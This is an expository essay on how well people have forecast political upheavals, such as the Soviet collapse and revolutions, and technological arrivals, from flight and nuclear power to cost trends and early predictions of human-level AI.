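*Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) reviews what Western specialists wrote before the Soviet collapse. In 1987 virtually all of them thought the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would stay within the Communist system. They disagreed mainly about how much he could change.

William Odom, a senior US Army analyst, argued that if Gorbachev wanted fundamental change, he had almost no chance of controlling it. Odom inferred that Gorbachev must want only to revive the old system. He was right that Gorbachev would lose control, but wrong to infer that Gorbachev would therefore not take the risk. Little's *Predictions* recommends this kind of reasoning, from leaders' aims and beliefs to their likely actions, and Odom's mistake shows how it can fail.

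Some specialists did better. In a 1969 book edited by the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, six of the fourteen articles treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet data to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, a combination found in no other country. His figures were good evidence that the system was in trouble, but they did not indicate when it might fall.

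Lipset and Bence used a distinction from the sociologist Daniel Bell to decide what the experts should have known. Social scientists can often follow gradual changes, such as slowing economic growth, but other changes depend on what a few rulers decide. They didn't blame anyone for failing to predict Gorbachev's decisions, but they thought experts should at least have described the Soviet Union as a country that could collapse, and most had not.

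Even Brzezinski, who thought the system was failing, gave no date. Shortly before the Soviet Union fell, he listed five possible outcomes, including its break-up, and thought years of inconclusive turmoil were the most likely.

### Andrei Amalrik and 1984

The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote his essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* between April and June 1969, according to *Amalrik's 1969 Predictions about the USSR Apply to Russia Now, Analyst Says* (Goble, 2009). It came out abroad the following year.

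Amalrik thought the government was relaxing its grip because it was growing old and weak, and that people were wrong to take this for renewal. Educated professionals wanted democratic reforms and the rule of law. Workers and collective farmers were discontented, and he expected violent anger if their living standards stopped rising. He also expected a war with China, which would leave the government too weak to hold the non-Russian peoples. Reeve's *New Notes from Underground* summarised the timetable as full-scale guerrilla war with China by 1980 and the collapse of the empire by 1985.

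Amalrik's choice of 1984 had little to do with this argument. He first thought of 1980, a round number, but a friend persuaded him to use the year in the title of George Orwell's novel. The title also made him sound surer than he was. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted how often Amalrik admitted that he might be wrong.

Amalrik died in a car crash in 1980. In 1984 the jailers of another dissident, Natan Sharansky, proudly reminded him that Amalrik was dead and the Soviet Union was still standing. It collapsed seven years later, more than 22 years after Amalrik wrote, when he had expected it to last about 15.

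Amalrik was partly right about the causes. *SovietSurvival*, a reader's note on the book, counts his predictions of a war with China and an explosion of nationalism as mistakes. The war never happened, but the judgement on nationalism seems too harsh. Lipset and Bence called nationalism the Achilles' heel of Communism, and the Soviet Union did split into fifteen countries along national lines. Amalrik was wrong, though, to expect anarchy and widespread violence, since most of the break-up was peaceful.

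### Randall Collins and the end of the century

Around 1980 the American sociologist Randall Collins predicted the decline of the Soviet empire from a general theory about how states gain and lose territory. Hall's *On collapse of USSR* traces the prediction to overextension, the idea that an empire weakens when it tries to hold more territory than its resources can support. Collins also thought Communism had lost its legitimacy, even among the privileged, because it had failed.

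He had trouble getting the article into a journal, and it finally appeared in his book of essays in 1986. He wrote that extensive decline would become very likely before the twenty-first century. He expected Russia to lose the Baltic states, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia if central power broke down, and it lost all of them in 1991.

| | Amalrik, 1969 | Collins, about 1980 |
|---|---|---|
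| Forecast | The regime collapses and the empire breaks up | The empire declines and may lose its outer republics |
| Date | Between 1980 and 1985 | Before the twenty-first century |
| Main causes | War with China, discontent, nationalism | Overextension, lost legitimacy, nationalism |
| Did it happen? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the date right? | No, it was about seven years too early | Yes, but the span was about 20 years |

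Collins has the better record on timing because he claimed less. "Extensive decline" is also a looser term than "collapse", so he could still have claimed some success if the Soviet Union had lost only Poland and Hungary.

Sociologists later argued over how much credit Randall Collins deserved for predicting the Soviet collapse. In *re*, a message to an academic mailing list, Sanderson (1995) confirmed that Collins had made the prediction before the event. But Sanderson wasn't convinced by the explanation, so he thought the prediction might have been luck. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* accepted the Soviet forecast as a prediction but classed another, about unemployment under capitalism, as only a warning. One success can't show whether the theory works, particularly when scholars picked it out because it had succeeded.

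### Why revolutions surprise the people who make them

The people closest to a revolution often fail to see it coming. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, collected examples:

- Early in 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The Tsar fell within weeks.
- In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure. He fled 16 months later.
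- Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

The economist Timur Kuran explained these failures by preference falsification, his term for publicly supporting something that one privately dislikes. In his theory, people weigh the discomfort of lying about their views against the rewards and punishments from others. Opposing the government alone is dangerous, but it becomes safer as more people do it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting before they will join.

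In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the revolutions of 1989. He illustrated it with ten people, whose thresholds are percentages of the group:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| After one change | 0 | **10** | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

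At first, person 1 protests regardless of what anyone else does, so 10% of the group is protesting. Persons 2 and 3 will join only once 20% are protesting, so they stay home and the protest never grows.

Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold falls from 20% to 10%. She joins person 1, which brings the protest to 20%, enough for person 3 to join. That raises it to 30%, enough for person 4, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Only person 10, whose threshold is 100%, does not join.

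The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46, so even a very accurate opinion poll of the group's average mood would have found almost no change. One person's threshold can also determine whether the protest spreads. If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, person 2 would have joined and the protest would have stopped at two people.

Kuran built on an earlier model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which Macy and Evtushenko describe. Granovetter imagined 100 people who each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. That threshold is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99, so all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead, only the first person riots. A reporter who saw only the results might conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful, although only one person's threshold differs.

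In his 1989 paper Kuran proposed a measure of how close a society is to revolution. If there is no open opposition now, it is:

revolutionary potential = share that would end up in opposition − share needed to set off the cascade

In one of his examples, the opposition would grow to 80% of the population, but only if people came to believe that it had more than 50%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another, everyone would join if people believed that it had more than 20%, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In a third, no cascade can start, and the potential is 0. Everyone in all three societies publicly supports the government, so they look the same from outside.

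A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes. Another 18% said they had, "but not that fast", and 76% said it had completely surprised them. Revolutions still seem inevitable in hindsight, because people who had kept quiet then say what they think, those who had supported the old government have reasons to pretend they hadn't, and historians find grievances everywhere.

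Kuran's account explains the surprise well, and he presented it at a conference in March 1988, before the revolutions in eastern Europe. But it is much harder to test on a particular revolution, because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, a summary of his work, notes that dictatorships also censor the opinion polls that might help. Macy and Evtushenko list other events that researchers have explained with similar models, including crime sprees, audience booing and failed share offerings, but explaining such events afterwards is easier than predicting them.

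Later models have added social networks. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer, 2025) studies how a street vendor's suicide in a small town could set off the Tunisian revolution. In its model, a quiet society becomes unstable once people's willingness to rebel despite repression passes a critical level. Some of the ties that people form during the uprising last, so a government needs harsher repression to regain control than it needed to keep it. Researchers could look for that effect in real countries, but to predict the date of an uprising, they would have to know how close the country was to the critical level and when something would push it over.

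In a 1995 journal symposium, Kuran argued that such revolutions would keep surprising people, while Collins thought a forecaster with the right theory and good data could predict them. Both can be right, because Collins had predicted a decline over about two decades, while Kuran's thresholds make it hard to predict the month, or even the year, when people will take to the streets.

### Tetlock's 284 experts

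Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the mid-1980s, after noticing that experts of every political view could explain Gorbachev's rise although almost none had predicted it. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had made about 27,500 forecasts. Most divided the probability among three outcomes, so some writers give the total as about 82,000.

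Tetlock typically asked forecasters whether a quantity, such as a country's growth rate or a party's share of seats, would stay about the same, go up or go down. He compared their answers with those of several simple rules. One gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and another assumed that the recent trend would continue. He also compared them with the predictions of formal statistical models, which needed more data.

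On average, the experts did little or no better than the rule that gave all three outcomes the same chance. Tetlock found no field in which they clearly beat crude extrapolation, and the statistical models were more accurate than either. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-read people from other fields. Outcomes that experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

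Some experts were consistently better than others. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing story around their idea.

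Journalists often summarise the study as showing that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, but it showed something narrower:

- Tetlock left out questions that he thought were too easy. Experts know many things about the future that nobody bothers to ask, such as that France will not invade Spain next year.
- The experts easily beat a group of undergraduates who had only a short briefing on each topic.
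- Their accuracy depended on lead time. They beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and came close to it on questions three to five years ahead.

As with recessions, simple rules also have an advantage because change is rare. Someone who predicted every year from 1969 to 1991 that the Soviet Union would survive the year would have been right 22 times out of 23, with a Brier score of 0.04, but would have missed the collapse. A forecaster's average score therefore doesn't show whether they would have foreseen the most important event.

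### Tournaments and superforecasters

Tetlock's experts had little practice at giving probabilities and little reason to improve. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament to find out how much more accurate forecasts could be. Five research teams competed on about 500 questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

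Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its combined forecasts beat those of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then stopped funding the competing research teams. The project gave some volunteers about an hour of training in probability, which improved their accuracy. It also put people in teams and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records.

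After the first year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that about 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one year to the next. If their success had been luck, only about 2% would have done so. Some of their later advantage came from working together in elite teams, but the project had selected them for accuracy before putting them in those teams.

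Superforecasters could also predict further ahead. Their forecasts 300 days before an outcome were more accurate than ordinary forecasters' at 100 days. This is a large difference, but most of the questions closed within a year, so the tournament did not test anyone on events a decade away. Tetlock and Gardner wrote that they knew of no evidence that people could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond what was obvious.

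### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock could test this with forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, when he asked experts for the chances that certain changes would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods had ended by 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023).

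They chose two subjects in which change is slow and rare: which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and which would have their borders redrawn. Specialists were more accurate than experts in other fields when forecasting nuclear weapons, but they had no such advantage on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time on borders than on nuclear weapons.

A likely reason is that a nuclear bomb takes years to build and needs reactors, enrichment plants and trained people, so a specialist can often see which governments have started and can rule out most of the others. But borders can change within months of an unexpected political crisis, as the Soviet Union's did.

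This is evidence of limited skill over decades. Very few countries acquired nuclear weapons in these years, so a few cases had a large effect on the scores. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but that a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

### Social scientists and simple models

If slow change is easier to forecast, social scientists should do well on gradual changes in public opinion. The Forecasting Collaborative tested them in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). Teams of researchers received past data on measures of American society, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast each measure's monthly values for a year from May 2020. The first round had 86 teams, and a second round six months later had 120 teams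 and used newer data.

The Collaborative compared the social scientists' forecasts with three simple methods. One used the historical average, another kept each measure near its latest value apart from random changes, and the third extended a straight line through the past data. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

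Teams did better if they had studied the subject they were forecasting, and if they used past data and simpler models. The test took place in the first year of the pandemic, and results might differ in a calmer year. But the pandemic should also have been an opportunity for experts, since they could have used their knowledge of how people respond to a crisis, which the simple models did not include.

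### Which political questions people can forecast

Good forecasters can beat chance, and often beat other people, on clearly worded questions about the next few months. Many of the people and decisions involved are already known, and there is less time for surprises. Over a year or so, forecasts of a steady measure such as public opinion should start from its past values and depart from them only for a good reason. At three to five years, Tetlock's experts had lost most of their advantage over chance.

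How hard an event is to forecast depends on more than how far away it is. A forecast of which countries might have nuclear weapons in 25 years can be better grounded than a forecast of whether a dictator will fall next spring, because developing the weapons takes slow work that specialists can watch, while the dictator's fall may depend on thresholds that people hide even from their friends. A forecaster can still estimate a yearly chance of such a fall from how often similar governments have fallen, and raise it if the economy is failing or the army is divided. In 1980, Feshbach's death rates and Collins's argument about overextension would have justified a higher chance of Soviet collapse than most specialists gave, but they offered no reason to choose 1991 over 1985 or 2000.

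## Arrival dates for earlier technologies

Experts have been wrong in both directions about when new technologies would arrive. These might seem easier to date than revolutions, because inventors usually work towards a machine on purpose and other people can often follow their progress. Flight and atomic energy arrived soon after leading figures had called them remote, while since the 1950s physicists have been promising fusion power within a few decades.

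### Flight

In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years (quoted in If Anyone Builds It, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*). The Times reasoned from evolution that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly easily, and one with no wings needed ten thousand, a machine made of lifeless matter would need far longer. The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later.

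Evolution was a poor reference class for predicting powered flight because it changes a wing over many generations, while the Wrights tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel within a few months.

Wilbur Wright had also been pessimistic. According to If Anyone Builds It, he predicted in 1901 that powered flight would take a thousand years, although in a 1908 speech he remembered saying fifty. Few people knew more about flight, but his latest glider had produced much less lift than he had calculated from published figures. He did not yet know that the figures were part of the reason.

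### What Leo Szilard knew about the bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method he was discussing, which was to fire protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of another method. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard patented the idea, but he didn't know which element would work. In December 1938, after years of disappointing experiments, he wrote to the British Admiralty to say there was no longer any need to keep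 the patent, which it held in secret. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. When Szilard heard the news, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

In August 1939 Szilard helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that Szilard could not have told Roosevelt that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Nobody knew how much uranium a bomb needed or how to purify it. Nobody had discovered plutonium, the material in the first bomb tested, and the United States had not decided to spend about $2 billion on the project. The letter suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane to carry.

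Szilard had good evidence that a bomb might be possible, because that depended on physics he understood. The date also depended on measurements nobody had made and decisions governments had not taken.

### Fusion within decades

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1980 an American law set a goal of running a demonstration fusion plant by the end of the century. Both dates passed without success. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had used about a hundred times as much energy as the reaction released.

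Some fusion dates came with conditions that people later forgot. In a 1976 plan, the US government's energy research agency said that a demonstration reactor could run by about 1990 with the most generous funding, but might never run if funding stayed flat. American spending later fell below even that flat level. The 1990 date was a conditional prediction in Popper's sense, and its condition wasn't met, so nobody knows whether more money would have produced a reactor by then.

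### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

People remember these cases because the errors were large. Researchers have scored whole collections of technology forecasts to find out how often they are right.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to judge the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to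 homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected much better, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculated that this means a chance of between 17% and 83%, so they must have given everything on the first list more than 83%. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than if they had said 50% every time. However, they denied that the book was an attempt to predict the future.

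Judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in any other field. Albright suggested that the computing forecasts did better because computing capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 and costs were falling.

Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked at the same forecasts and thought that progress in electronics had misled people about everything else. Someone in 1966 who extended past trends would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. This is consistent with the high score for computing, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 is still right if it arrives early. Kay also noted that some technically feasible inventions, such as automated grocery stores, failed for lack of demand.

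### How the definition of a hit changes the score

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested dates more strictly. They analysed about 300 technology forecasts and counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were.

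Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about dates, but that forecasts from experts named more events that eventually happened.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents on subjects including technology, energy and population, and could check 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 35% of those were hits. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%, while economic forecasts did worst.

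Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the difference may reflect the questions chosen for that study.

Mullins concluded that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for experts, who scored below 21%. The statistical test was for methods clearly worse than guessing, and a method that doesn't test as worse isn't thereby shown to be better. The 21% figure also depends on the assumption that events could fall anywhere within a 59-year period.

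Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found almost no effect of lead time. The hit rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the permitted error grew with lead time, from three years at ten years ahead to nine years at thirty, so the longest forecasts could be less precise and still count as hits.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology would be available by 2020 in any advanced country. A tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use counted as available. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

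| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | A good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the lead time | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on several subjects, at least ten years ahead | Within 30% of the lead time, or within a range the forecaster gave | 35% |
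| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | Available by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from how the two studies scored predictions. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and an army had it by 2002. Kott and Perconti would count a hit because the weapon was available by 2020, while Fye and colleagues would count a miss because their window would not open until mid-2012. Kott and Perconti measured whether forecasters knew what was coming within about 25 years, which is easier than knowing when it would arrive.

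Like Albright, they also found that forecasts about computing did better. Forecasts of technologies for sensing, communication and handling information scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to mention.

The claim by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues that dates are too late as often as too early also needs care. Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. A forecast of human hibernation by 2000 was certainly too early, but the average leaves it out because it has no arrival date.

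### Vague forecasts and missing records

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the forecasts behind several of these studies in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout that period and beyond, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Another predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer, or any other machine of the time, would qualify.

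Some forecasters seem to have predicted things that already existed. The RAND study forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they themselves had misunderstood such forecasts.

A precise forecast can be hard to check too. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. The two sources the researchers found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 or over. In all, the researchers could not settle 43% of the usable forecasts. If vague or obscure forecasts are also more likely to be wrong, leaving them out makes the record look better than it was.

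Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Kott and Perconti removed caveats such as "it is possible" and scored the remaining claim as if the forecaster had been sure. Few studies have a good benchmark for how hard the forecasts were. Because so much is left to judgement, people can read the same history differently. A forum post, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, reports that Luu considered futurists' record quite bad and disagreed with Holden Karnofsky about it.

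### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Popper thought it was logically impossible to know today what people will discover later. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with two people in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

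The argument has three steps:

1. To predict a discovery in detail, a forecaster must say what it consists of.
2. Someone who can say this, and has good reasons to believe it, has already made the discovery.
3. So nobody can predict in detail a discovery that is still in the future.

*Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction* (Rosenberg, 1993) examines what scientific innovation means for forecasts of society. The argument applies only to predicting innovations in detail. People could describe what a flying machine would do long before they knew how to build one, and Szilard described a chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element would sustain it. A person who has already made a discovery can also predict that others will make it, which is one reason Szilard urged physicists to keep their uranium results secret in 1939.

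The argument counts more strongly against predictions of dates. A forecaster who knows only what a machine will do can't list the problems that remain, and so can't estimate how long they will take to solve. Szilard, for example, could not have allowed time for producing plutonium before anyone knew it existed.

One reply is that the combined effect of many inventions can be predictable even if individual inventions are not. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, thousands of small improvements might lower the cost of a product at a steady rate, although nobody could describe the next one. As an example, Kott wrote in War on the Rocks that a combined measure of weapons' performance has grown fairly regularly over 700 years.

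### Moore's law and falling costs

Moore's law is the best-known trend of this kind. It began when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. According to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the pace later slowed to a doubling every two years. A ten-year forecast based on yearly doubling would multiply the number by 1,024, while one based on the slower pace would multiply it by 32. The article describes S-shaped curves as an alternative, since progress often slows as a technology matures.

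Researchers also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. A rival rule, Wright's law, comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production. It links cost to experience, measured by the total number of units ever made:

- Moore's law: cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*), where *t* is time in years
- Wright's law: cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is total production so far

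*B*, *m* and *w* are constants that researchers estimate from past data, separately for each rule.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They made forecasts using only the data available up to a past year, then compared them with what happened. This is a much better test than fitting a curve to the whole record, as von Foerster and colleagues did with population. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

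The two are close because total production usually grows exponentially too. If it grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law makes cost fall as e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* equal to *w* × *g*. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

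### How the error grows with lead time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such forecasts. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. The shocks add up over time, and the forecaster has only estimated the yearly trend, so any mistake in it grows with every year ahead. If *τ* is the lead time and *m* is now the number of past yearly changes used, the average squared error is proportional to:

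*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the mistaken trend. The square root gives the typical error, shown here in multiples of an ordinary yearly shock:

| Lead time | Using 5 past changes | Using 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The real squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies, because shocks in successive years tended to go the same way. Once they allowed for that, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones. This is strong evidence that people can forecast costs and know roughly how wrong they may be. The same kind of test let Clairaut state his margin for Halley's Comet.

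Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecasting technology prices gives wide margins of error. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. For 2030, the formula gives a middle estimate of about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

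These forecasts give less precise dates when progress is slow. If a price falls by 10% a year, an error of a factor of two in the predicted price moves the date at which it reaches a given level by about seven years. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, so the same error moved the date by less than a year and a half. Transistor costs also fluctuated more, but not enough to cancel this advantage. This may partly explain why forecasts about computing scored so well.

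The study's selection of technologies also makes progress look somewhat more predictable than it was. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to drop. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

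Extending a cost trend also requires a product that already has a cost. Forecasters in 1903 had no earlier powered flights to extrapolate from, and in 1933 they had no nuclear chain reaction to measure. Even with a good trend, a forecaster has to know what level is enough and whether progress will continue until it is reached. Fusion researchers knew roughly what their reactors had to achieve, and from about 1970 a standard measure of performance doubled roughly every two years. Progress stalled in the late 1990s, when the next step required a much larger machine. Governments took years to agree to build it, and the machine, ITER in southern France, was still under construction in 2025.

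## Human-level AI: dates given from 1957 to 2020

AI researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the earliest dates passed decades ago. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed forecast of its time, with a median of about 2050. She extended trends in computing, much as Farmer and Lafond did with prices, but she also had to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. Within five years, computing and algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed.

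### Simon, Minsky and the early optimists

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

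Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these quotations to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate how optimistic some of them were. Just after his 1960 prediction, Simon listed work in which people would keep an advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. In another famous quotation, published in *Life* magazine in 1970, Minsky said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The quotation may be false, because Minsky denied saying it and the article had errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

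The mathematician I. J. Good gave a later date as time passed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser put the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973, but not everyone was optimistic even then. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years. Another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly thought it would take more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that published predictions from before 1980 looked more optimistic than later ones, but that answers to a larger early survey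 did not.

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was. A second wave of excitement about AI came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly about "expert systems", programs that copied specialists' decisions in one narrow field.

### Always about twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this claim against 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

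The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for dates 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the expected death, so they found little support for the theory.

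A date twenty years away is convenient for a researcher because it makes their work seem important and probably won't be proved wrong during their career. But an unbiased forecaster who thinks AI has a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year would also give a median of 20 years whenever they were asked. The clustering of predictions around twenty years is therefore a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't prove it.

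Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same spread of dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread their spreadsheet for this comparison. It had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, and they had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

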